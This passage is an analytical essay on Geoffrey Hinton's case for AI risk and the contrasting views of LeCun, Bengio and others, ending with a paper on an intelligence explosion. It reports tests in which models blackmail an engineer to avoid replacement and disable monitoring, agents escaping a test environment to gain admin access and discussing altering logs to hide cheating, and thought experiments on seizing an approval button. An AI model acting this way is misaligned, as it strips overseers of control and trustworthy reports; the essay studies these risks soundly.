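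People cannot share knowledge by averaging the connections in their brains, because no two brains have the same connections. In a 2025 interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton explained that people have to use sentences instead, and the listener's brain must work out from the words how to change its own connections. A sentence carries perhaps a hundred bits, while the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, at 16 bits each, take up about 6.5 trillion bits.

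The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out in 2025 that a released model normally does not get better at a job over months as an employee does, because developers stop changing its weights. Ten thousand copies answering ten thousand customers therefore learn nothing lasting to share until the developer collects records of their work and trains the model again. Hinton's claim that networks share what they learn "instantly" is true of training but exaggerates what happens in use.

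But the pooling Hinton describes already happens in training, which is enough to explain how one model can know so much. Patel himself expects very rapid progress if developers find a way for copies to learn on the job and combine the results. So his objection is more to Hinton's timing than to his conclusion.

### A better learning method than the brain's

Hinton bases this premise on a comparison between the brain and large language models. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and he estimated that the largest models of 2023 had a trillion at most. Yet he told MIT Technology Review that GPT-4 "knows hundreds of times more than any one person does". If a network can store so much more in about a hundredth of the connections, its learning method may be better than the brain's.

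The obvious objection is that the network learns from far more data than a person does. Michael Frank, a psychologist at Stanford, estimated in 2023 that language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child. Hinton accepts that they also use far more energy, and has joked that the brain runs on a cup of coffee and a slice of toast. But he argues that the comparison of how much data each needs should start after the network's initial training. A trained language model can learn a new task from a few examples, and at that stage, he says, people no longer learn faster.

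This reply is weaker than it looks. When a language model picks up a task from examples in its input, its weights stay the same, so it isn't learning the task through backpropagation. The model gained this ability from earlier training with backpropagation, which required an enormous amount of text.

A fairer comparison counts both connections and experience. Someone who lives for 80 years has about 2.5 billion seconds of experience and 40,000 connections for each second, while Llama 3.1 405B had about 38 tokens of training text for each weight. The brain has to learn as much as it can from limited experience, whereas the network has to fit a great deal of experience into few connections. Backpropagation may well be better at fitting knowledge into few connections and worse at learning from little data. The comparison is still rough, because a connection between neurons is more complicated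 than a single number. An advantage in fitting knowledge into few connections may be enough for Hinton's argument, provided that companies can keep supplying data and electricity.

### Control as a subgoal

A subgoal is something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. If a company tells an AI agent to keep a website running, the agent can't do so if someone switches it off, and it can do the job more easily with more computers. Hinton argues that any capable agent will notice this. In Playtech's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” spune că relația omenirii cu AI-ul superinteligent va semăna*, he says that such agents will have the subgoals of staying in existence and gaining more control.

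Steven Pinker, a critic of the past-tense model, rejected this kind of fear in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. He argued that people who hold it confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In his view, humans have both because they evolved in competition with one another, but an engineer can build a system that solves problems without wanting power. LeCun makes a similar argument.

Hinton replies that the danger does not depend on an inherited drive. Mind Revolution's *Geoffrey Hinton's Warning* reports that he thinks an AI will work out for itself that it can't achieve its goals if it no longer exists. This answers Pinker's point about evolution, but it assumes that the system plans well ahead and pursues its goal without much restraint, since an agent with a small task and a clear stopping point would gain little from taking over anything.

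Hinton also points to how models behave in tests. Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 access to fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair, and the model often threatened to reveal the affair. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* quotes Hinton as saying that nobody trained the model to do this and that it had learned the method from text on the internet. Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model little choice except blackmail or accepting its replacement, so the result shows that a model can produce such a plan, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use. According to Digi24's *„Nașul AI” a dezvăluit singura soluție pentru ca omenirea să poată supraviețui*, OpenAI also reported a model that tried to disable its monitoring in 5 per cent of tests in which it had reason to expect a shutdown.

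A more serious case came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Digi24's *„Nașul AI” îi va avertiza pe liderii UE* reports that they gained administrator access, set up a discussion board and debated how to hide their cheating by altering logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at discovering how the test was scored. The agents thus sought access and concealment as a means to a test result, much as Hinton's premise predicts, but nothing in METR's finding suggests that they planned to gain lasting control over people.

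### Whether the less intelligent can stay in control

Hinton likes to ask interviewers how many examples they know of a much less intelligent thing controlling a much more intelligent one. Alex Kantrowitz answered "Zero" in an interview quoted in Mind Revolution. Hinton allows one exception, a baby controlling its mother. He expects people to be in the position of three-year-olds dealing with adults.

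Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that this way of thinking confuses intelligence with power. What a system can do to the world depends on what people connect it to. People can limit its permissions, monitor it, require approval for important actions and use other software to check its work, all without being cleverer than the system.

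Hinton does not expect such limits to last. He says a superintelligent AI would find ways around them and could manipulate people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his view, because the agents escaped an environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. It also partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because people discovered the attack within days and OpenAI could then tighten its controls.

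The premise rests on a few doubtful cases. Nobody has ever dealt with anything generally more intelligent than people, and children do not design their parents or choose what their parents learn. The lack of examples is a good reason for caution, but it is little help in estimating how likely people are to fail.

### A chance of 10 to 20 per cent

In December 2024 a BBC radio interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his earlier estimate of a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. He answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." News reports presented this as an increase. The Romanian report *Geoffrey Hinton avertizează*, for example, stated in its headline that the risk had risen to 20%, and described the figure as the chance that AI would lead to human extinction within three decades.

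In April 2025 Hinton gave CBS News the same range, 10 to 20 per cent, for the risk that AI would eventually take control from humans. People could lose control and survive, so the two estimates should differ unless he thinks loss of control almost always leads to extinction. He had said in 2024 that his own estimate was above 50 per cent, and that he quoted the lower range to account for people he knew who thought the risk was smaller. The range is therefore a compromise among opinions, and nobody has calculated it from the four premises.

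His forecasts of when AI will surpass people have also changed.

| Date of statement | What Hinton was estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | AI that matches people | Not before 2070 |
| Before 2023 | AI more intelligent than people | 30 to 50 years away, or longer |
| May 2023 | The same | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" |
| August 2025 | Artificial general intelligence | 5 to 20 years |
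| November 2026 | AI more intelligent than people | "It might happen within 10 years" |

Hinton's estimate changed most in the spring of 2023. For more than two years afterward, he kept the same range of 5 to 20 years, so the dates moved from 2028–2043 to 2030–2045. His November 2026 statement implies a date of 2036 or earlier, but only as a possibility.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia said that Hinton's figure was "not grounded on science" and that all his predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was describing a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that someone who heard a bus had a 10 per cent chance of crashing would not get on it (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

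The bus comparison shows why a 10 per cent risk would matter, but it gives no basis for the figure. Huang is right about that, although the same applies to anyone who claims the risk is close to zero. His other claim is too sweeping, since Hinton was right about neural networks when most of the field disagreed. But some of Hinton's forecasts have failed. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better within about five years, but hospitals still need radiologists.

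### Mothers and babies

Hinton had little to say about a solution until August 2025, when he spoke at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He said that companies could not keep a superintelligent AI submissive, and proposed giving it something like a mother's instinct to care for her child. "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," he said, as Fortune (2025) reports. He called this the only good outcome, because an AI that did not look after people would replace them. He admitted that he did not know how to give an AI such an instinct.

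The proposal follows from Hinton's premise that a more intelligent system will end up in charge whatever people do. If so, its attitude towards people matters more than any restriction on it. An AI that could rewrite its own program might remove its care for people, but Hinton thinks one that really cared would not want to. He says most mothers would refuse an offer to switch off their maternal instinct, because they would not want their baby to come to harm.

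Fei-Fei Li, who had led the creation of ImageNet, objected that people should never give up their dignity, and argued for AI that protects dignity and autonomy. Emmett Shear, who was briefly head of OpenAI in 2023 and now runs the start-up Softmax, thought building cooperative relationships between people and AI would work better than instilling human values. Playtech reports both responses. Li's objection concerns what people ought to accept. Hinton could reply that a superintelligent AI would leave them no choice, but that reply depends on his premise that control will fail.

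In practice, it is hard to tell whether an AI cares about people. Training on human preferences rewards answers that people like, so it might produce a system that cares or one that only acts as if it does. By Hinton's own argument, a system with other goals would have a reason to seem caring while people could still switch it off.

The comparison also stretches the meaning of control. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where they live and what it eats. Babies also grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people in Hinton's picture would remain dependent. He is in effect asking people to accept the loss of control and to make sure beforehand that it ends well.

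### What he asked of governments in 2026

Hinton's other proposals are more conventional. He has asked governments to promise not to build battlefield robots, and told CBS News that companies should spend about a third of their computing power on safety research. He thinks only regulation can force them to do more. "My worry is that the invisible hand is not going to keep us safe," he says in an interview quoted by ZME Science.

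In September 2026 Hinton took part in a closed briefing for members of the United States Senate. That month Pergram (2026), in *Reporter's Notebook*, reported his warning that Congress had a year at most to act. In an interview of 6 October, summarised in Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said the briefing had made him slightly more optimistic, but that the senators who came were already concerned about AI and so did not represent Congress. He thought there might be one or two years left to prepare. A week later he signed a joint letter on containing AI models that can hack.

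Hinton especially liked one idea from the briefing, that companies should have to show an AI model is safe before releasing it, as drug companies do with new medicines. He described it in a *Guardian* interview published on 3 November. According to Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, a company would give an independent authority "very good statistical evidence" that its model did more good than harm. He compared the present approach, in which companies release their models first and anyone harmed has to sue afterwards, to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in the 1950s and 1960s.

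The scheme would move the burden of proof to the companies, which know most about their models. The statistics would be harder than they are for drugs. If a company runs 3,000 tests without a dangerous failure, it can be 95 per cent confident only that failures occur in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 cases. That is not reassuring for a product that handles millions of requests a day, and the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Approval before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because it happened during testing and involved an unreleased model. Regulators would also need to control how companies test and use models internally.

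Hinton told the *Guardian* that the attack resembled the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*. That accident did little direct harm but was a warning. He then predicted, "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He meant something on the scale of an AI cyberattack on the power supply or a week-long failure of the financial system, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. He thought people could recover from it and that it might make world leaders "other than Trump" pay attention.

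It will be clear by the end of 2027 whether he was right, but most of his warnings can't be checked by a set date. The nuclear comparison also has a less hopeful side. American regulators tightened their rules after Three Mile Island, but the Chernobyl disaster happened seven years later in the Soviet Union, where those rules did not apply. This is a reason to want international rules, as Hinton does.

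Hinton was harshest about company heads. He told the *Guardian* he believed that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understood the risks but would "rather have the money". He did not trust Altman at all. Yet he denied being a "doomer" and still thought a wonderful future was possible. "My gut is that we're still in control," he said, though he thought staying in control would take a big effort.

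Eight days later Hinton sounded more alarmed. Paul Christiano was in Toronto giving a series of lectures named after Hinton. Christiano is a researcher who had helped develop training on human preferences and had joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. He spoke of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said he had been telling people AI might surpass them within ten years, but that Christiano thought it might happen in the next 18 months. "And that's terrifying," Hinton said, as Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports. He was passing on a forecast from someone he respects, but the headline in Digi24 gave Christiano's three-year warning as Hinton's message.

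On 13 November he addressed European Union leaders at a closed meeting in Dublin. According to LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, the Irish premier Micheál Martin told reporters afterwards that Hinton had argued strongly for global regulation and presented himself as a scientist, not a policy expert. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told them that he had spoken of "runaway AI" and called on Europe to start a system of global governance. She also mentioned the comparison with testing medicines.

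A week later, Hinton said in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) that there was "a significant chance" that AI would exterminate humanity. He welcomed Anthropic's openness about the dangers of its products, but he doubted its argument that it should carry on in case China gets there first, and preferred to slow everyone down. Dir.bg's fuller account, *Кръстникът на AI": Все още сме нямали AI-Чернобил. Но той ще дойде*, describes two ways a superintelligent AI might kill people, by designing new viruses or gaining access to nuclear weapons. Hinton wanted developers to train AI to behave well instead of making it ever more determined to reach its goals.

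He has also said repeatedly that nobody will stop AI development, because it is too useful and too profitable. This is compatible with his views on slowing AI and requiring approval, since neither means abandoning it. But he has no clear account of how competing companies and countries would agree to slow down, and he says policy is not his field.

### Regret and Oppenheimer

When Hinton left Google, he told the *New York Times* that he partly regretted his life's work. *Fortune* reported that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. After winning the Nobel Prize in 2024, he explained that he would do the same again in the same circumstances, but was worried about how it would turn out. He distinguished this kind of regret from the guilt people feel when they have done something they knew was wrong.

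In August 2025, Hinton said he wished he had thought about safety earlier. That December, Zhao (2025) asked him in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* whether he had helped push humanity into a dangerous future. Hinton answered that without him things might have been delayed by "a week or two", so he did not feel very guilty. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he told the BBC's *Newsnight* much the same, although he was also "very sad" about what AI had become.

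A week or two is probably too short an estimate, given how long backpropagation went almost unused before the San Diego group's demonstrations. Even if someone else would probably have done the work, that does not remove all responsibility for it, since everyone in the field could say the same. Hinton seems to know this, since he called this argument an excuse.

In the *Guardian* interview, Hinton went further than before, saying that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". Many reports left out the "might be". NDTV reported that humanity "would have been" better off, as did the headline in Tom's Guide.

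Journalists often compare Hinton with J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and later called for international control of them. *Fortune* (2023) made the comparison when Hinton spoke against battlefield robots. When people asked how he could work on something so dangerous, Hinton himself used to paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. The *New York Times* reported that he had stopped saying this by May 2023.

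He told Bartlett in 2025 that the atomic bomb was good for only one thing and was obviously dangerous, whereas AI is useful for many things, including medicine and education. He thinks governments will not give AI up for this reason. He also differs from Oppenheimer in that Oppenheimer ran a single large project, while Hinton, as his estimate of a week or two reflects, sees himself as one of many contributors. But he has taken on a public role similar to Oppenheimer's. In the 2026 documentary *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, quoted by Știrile ProTV, he says that his reputation has made him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it.

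## Where the other researchers stand on risk

Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, and the three now disagree about the risks of AI. Hinton and Bengio fear that people could lose control of it. LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini (2026) reports in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He thinks that language models will never reach human-level intelligence, that an intelligent machine has no built-in reason to want power, and that engineers can design safe goals into it.

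### LeCun on language models

LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, in September 2026 that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). One of his arguments, which he has used in talks since 2023, is a short calculation. Suppose that each token a model writes has a small probability e of taking the answer off course, that these errors are independent, and that the model can never recover from one. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

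(1 − e)^n

If e is 1 per cent, this comes to 37 per cent for 100 tokens and about 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

The weak point is the assumption that models don't recover from mistakes, because models trained to reason often notice a mistake and go back. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that the best systems could manage only AI research tasks that took human experts seconds in 2023, but now complete ones that take hours or days. If errors piled up as the formula implies, systems would almost always fail at tasks that long.

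LeCun has also objected that language models spend a fixed amount of computation on every response and cannot think at length about a hard problem, according to dig.watch's *Steering the future of AI*. This objection is much weaker now. A transformer does roughly the same amount of work for each token, but a reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, and it writes more for harder questions.

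His argument about the physical world has held up better. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, with the optic nerves carrying about 2 million bytes a second, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. That is about as much data as a large language model's training text, which nobody could read in a lifetime. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the two totals are not really comparable. But text plausibly leaves out a great deal that a robot needs to know about how objects move and break.

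It is less clear that an AI system needs this knowledge to be dangerous. In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction and said that today's AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (reported in 박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). That exception is large, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only software skills, and most AI research consists of mathematics and software.

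### His alternative

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence). LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* reports that the company raised 1.03 billion dollars at a valuation of 3.5 billion before it had a product. Alexandre Lebrun runs it, and LeCun is executive chairman.

AMI Labs works on world models, which predict how a situation will develop. It starts from LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene into a vector, and another does the same for a later scene. A third network predicts the later vector from the earlier one, and the error is the distance between the prediction and the actual vector. The system does not have to predict every pixel. IO+'s *Europe's $1B AI bet* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which must predict where a bouncing ball will go but not the exact texture of its surface.

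If the networks turn every scene into the same vector, the prediction is always perfect by this error measure, but the system has learned nothing. Training therefore needs something extra to keep the vectors different.

In December 2025 LeCun and some of his future AMI colleagues published a model of this type for images and language. By their account, it had 1.6 billion weights and understood images as well as models with 2 billion, while needing 2.85 times fewer decoding steps. That saving is useful but far from evidence of a route to human-level intelligence. LeCun told a conference in July 2026 that he had left Meta to build world models and that language models were a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He now has a financial interest in being right about this, and the companies that sell language models have the opposite interest.

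### Whether intelligence brings a wish for power

LeCun has reasons for calm besides the limits of language models. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 opinion piece in Scientific American, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued, as Pinker had, that people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. They wrote that intelligence by itself does not create such a wish, any more than horns do. Orangutans are intelligent and mostly solitary, and the females do not seek dominance. Machines did not evolve by natural selection, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct.

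Hinton counters that control helps with almost any goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the same point to LeCun on Facebook in 2019, and Bengio pressed LeCun to answer it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

Russell's example was a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. To put numbers on it, suppose the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that a person will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot does nothing, its expected reward is 0.99. Pressing a button that disables the person would raise its expected reward to 1, so the robot would press it even without a survival instinct or malice.

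LeCun answered that the robot would no longer need to survive once it had delivered the coffee, and that only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. If the machine misbehaved, he said, people could add new terms to its goals, much as laws and education shape human goals. He also argued that the machine would be physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop it would win if both had similar computing power.

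In the coffee example, LeCun is right that a safeguard solves the problem. With a penalty of 10 for harming the person, pressing the button gives the robot 1 − 10 = −9, so it leaves the button alone. Any penalty above 0.01 would be enough. But the designer has to know about the button. If the robot can also lock the door or copy its program to another computer, and neither carries a penalty, it can still get the full reward of 1. In the real world, nobody can list every such option in advance.

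Adding terms to the objective later works only if the machine lets people change its goals, and a machine with the wrong goals would have the same reason to prevent this as to prevent its shutdown. LeCun's claim about a defensive machine also needs more support than he gave it, because a single uncovered gap may be enough for an attacker.

So by 2019 LeCun had accepted Russell's logic for a badly designed machine. He denied that anyone competent would build one.

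### Building the goals in

LeCun calls his design objective-driven AI and described its architecture in a 2022 paper. The system's world model predicts the result of a possible sequence of actions. A separate module gives that result a penalty, partly for failing at the task and partly for breaking guardrails. The system searches for the actions with the lowest total penalty before it acts. If every part has usable slopes, the system can pass them backwards from the predicted penalty to the planned actions, as control engineers did for rockets in 1960.

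For example, suppose a kitchen robot is carrying a knife. Going straight past a person has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 10, while a longer route has a task cost of 5 and no guardrail cost. The totals are 12 and 5, so the robot takes the longer route. A language model has no separate step like this, and learns which answers people prefer from examples and ratings. LeCun thinks this difference makes his design easier to control.

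In August 2025, when Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun wrote on LinkedIn that this was "a simplified version" of his own idea. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* reports that LeCun considered two guardrails essential, submission to humans and empathy. He would also add many simple rules, and The Decoder quotes one about not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife.

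The two proposals have less in common than LeCun suggested. Both would build concern for people into machines, but LeCun wants machines that obey, while Hinton made his proposal because he thinks machines will not stay obedient.

LeCun's 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lists possible built-in drives, including one that rewards the system "when perceiving joy in nearby humans". *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* objects that a system with this drive could make people happy, but could also drug them or fill its camera's view with pictures of smiling faces. Nobody can write a formula for recognising joy, so the drive has to rely on a trained network, and as a guardrail it is no more reliable than that network.

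LeCun often compares AI with aircraft, which engineers made safe through careful design and regulation. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets. The comparison is a stronger argument for regulating AI than for being unworried about it, because aviation took decades to become safe and many of its rules followed crashes that investigators could study. A capable AI planner may also search for gaps in its own safety system when exploiting them helps it meet its objective, which an aircraft does not do.

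The Hugging Face attack tested both views. LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about it. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed closed test environments that were "leaky and horribly designed". He is probably right that better containment would have stopped the attack. But the agents were supposed to work separately, as Chan and colleagues point out, and nobody asked them to work together or tamper with their records. LeCun's criticism of OpenAI also makes it harder to share his confidence in engineers, since he is saying that a leading company failed at a basic safeguard.

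Hinton has complained on social media that LeCun gives great weight to his own opinion and very little to those of equally qualified experts. Their disagreement is a fair reason for LeCun to doubt that the risk is almost zero, but it doesn't show which side has the better argument.

### Bengio's change of mind

Bengio began studying neural networks as a graduate student in Montreal in the late 1980s, after reading Hinton's papers. Before 2023 he campaigned against autonomous weapons and worked on ethical guidelines for AI, but he thought human-level machines were decades or even a century away. He has said he knew Russell's arguments but did not take them seriously enough.

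In the months after its release, ChatGPT led Bengio to shorten his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking for a pause in the training of the largest models. That May he told the BBC he felt "lost" over his life's work. He has since written that researchers find it hard to accept that their work might do great harm, and that this had probably affected his own judgement. He has also spoken about looking at his young grandson and wondering what future the boy would have.

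Bengio worries most about agents, which are systems that pursue goals over time by acting in the world. Suppose an agent gets a point each time a person presses a button to approve its work, and good work is approved nine times in ten. Over 1,000 tasks, it can expect 900 points. If it takes control of the button, it can get all 1,000, and it then has a reason to stop people from taking the button back. The better the agent is at planning, the more likely it is to find this option. Training on human text can also lead to this problem, because people protect themselves and the models imitate people.

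The example assumes that the agent wants the points. Training by reward may instead produce an agent with a rough set of habits that usually earn points, and such an agent might never think of the button. Bengio replies that nobody can currently tell which kind of agent a training run has produced.

Zador and LeCun wrote in 2019 that intelligence "does not provide the goal itself". Bengio agrees but draws a different conclusion. He thinks that if intelligence and goals can be separated, people should build intelligent systems without goals.

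### Scientist AI and LawZero

In February 2025 Bengio and a dozen colleagues proposed such a system under the name Scientist AI. It would explain and predict the world but not try to change it. One part would generate theories that fit the data and give each a probability, and another would use all the theories to answer questions. The system would treat a sentence in its training text as something a person said, which might be false, so that it could study human motives without acquiring them.

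One use would be as a guard on somebody else's agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the chance that the action will do harm:

P(harm) = Σ_i P(theory i given the data) × P(harm if theory i is true)

Suppose there is a 0.9 probability that the correct theory is one under which the chance of harm is 0.1 per cent, and a 0.1 probability that it is one under which the chance is 30 per cent. Weighting each estimate by its theory's probability gives 0.0009 + 0.03, or about 3.1 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guard blocks the action, whereas a system that relied only on the more probable theory would allow it.

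The idea has serious difficulties. No computer can go through every possible theory, so a real system would have to approximate the sum with a network, which might assign high probability to wrong answers. Someone could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. Bengio and his colleagues recognise this danger and want restrictions on how people use the system. Meanwhile, companies are selling agents because customers want work done.

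Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The name refers to a law that the novelist Isaac Asimov added to his laws of robotics, which puts protecting humanity above everything else. LawZero started with about $30 million in donations, roughly a thirtieth of what AMI Labs raised.

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned after a summit of governments in November 2023. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the latest in February 2026. As chair, he must summarise the evidence rather than his own opinions. Hinton contributed to the report, as did Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject much of Hinton's reasoning. According to the 2026 edition, experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is, and current systems lack the abilities needed for it but are improving in relevant ways. The edition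 also reports that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

That edition came out five months before the Hugging Face attack. By November 2026, Bengio was speaking more urgently. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, he worried that society was not ready for what was coming.

### Others from the same circle

Hopfield signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause. After he won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he said by video link that recent advances in AI were "very unnerving". As a physicist, he disliked a technology whose limits he did not understand. He mentioned ice-nine, a substance that escapes and freezes all the world's water in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. He wanted much more research into how neural networks work. His worry is less specific than Hinton's, since it does not require AI to have goals.

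Schmidhuber takes nearly the opposite view. He said in interviews in 2023 that nobody could stop AI, because countries have different aims, and that most AI research makes people's lives longer, healthier and easier. He has long expected machines that set their own goals and become far more intelligent than people. But he thinks they will be interested mainly in one another, and will move into space, where most of the energy and materials are. He therefore accepts Hinton's forecast about intelligence but rejects his conclusion. In this argument, he gives no strong reason why the machines would leave the Earth's resources alone before leaving.

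Michael Jordan, who studied with Rumelhart in San Diego and designed an early recurrent network, thinks the debate is about the wrong thing. In a 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, he described an ultrasound during his wife's pregnancy. The doctor saw white spots around the baby's heart, said they indicated a higher risk of Down syndrome, and offered a test that carried a small risk of killing the baby. Jordan found that the statistics behind this advice came from an older, lower-resolution machine, and he suspected the spots were just noise. He concluded that many parents were probably taking the test because of this mistake, and that some healthy babies had died.

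Jordan thinks the pressing task is to build large systems of data and decisions that do not fail in such ways, and that talk of human-like intelligence distracts from it. In 2021 he complained to the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that people spoke as if computers contained an intelligence that competes with humans. His example is a real and neglected kind of harm, but it does not rule out the other kind. He made both statements before ChatGPT was released, but in a 2025 paper he still objected to using human cognition as the standard for the technology, and asked for more attention to markets and other ways people act together.

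Sejnowski has written more about what language models are than about whether they are dangerous. In a 2023 paper on what he called the reverse Turing test, he suggested that a model's apparent intelligence may partly reflect that of the person talking to it. No clear statement by him on a loss of control has turned up, and none at all by McClelland. Werbos wrote a book chapter, published in 2018, whose title refers to "urgent risks" from connecting the new AI to the internet of things (networked everyday devices and machines). Rumelhart died in 2011 and Williams in February 2024, and no statement on AI risk by either has turned up.

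### Who signed what

In the pause letter, published in March 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should work to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, alongside the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it too.

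The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 went much further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
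| Bengio | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LeCun | No | No | No signature found | No |
| Hopfield | Yes | No signature found | No signature found | No |

Hinton was still at Google when the pause letter came out. LeCun wrote at the time that he disagreed with its premise. Schmidhuber, Jordan, Sejnowski, McClelland and Werbos did not co-write the 2026 paper.

The 2026 paper has 22 authors. Besides Hinton and Bengio, they include Andrew Barto, who developed the basic methods of reinforcement learning in the 1980s; Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Eric Horvitz, chief scientific officer of Microsoft. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

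### The paper on an intelligence explosion

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean a speed-up in which AI does the work of improving AI and compresses years of progress into months or less. They focus on better software because companies can deploy an improved model almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years.

Chan and colleagues begin with figures from Anthropic, which reported that its AI systems completed 26 per cent of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent in March. These are the company's own measurements, and Clark works there. Chan and colleagues also note that AI systems still cheat on tasks, misrepresent their work, and fail at some problems that experienced researchers can solve.

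They then estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI has enough computing power to produce about 10¹³ tokens a day. In one test of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on up to eight hours' work. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million to allow for error. The estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

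Whether such a workforce would keep speeding up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Chan and colleagues use a model from economics. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, progress follows

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A larger λ means extra labour helps more, and a larger β means ideas get harder to find faster. Once AI does all the research, better software means proportionally more labour, so E grows in step with A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). Progress accelerates when the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, because each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and slows when r is below 1.

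A 2025 analysis of past progress in three areas of AI research found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, a difference of 0.39. With that difference, each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

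The result is very sensitive to r. With λ at 0.8 and β at 1, each doubling would take 15 per cent longer than the last, and the explosion would not last. The 90 per cent ranges for two of the three areas include values of r that low. Past estimates may also be too high, because computing power grew while software improved and may have caused some of the improvement. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that take months. The authors discuss these limits and say the evidence is preliminary and mixed. They still think AI may do most of the research within a few years, and possibly all of it.

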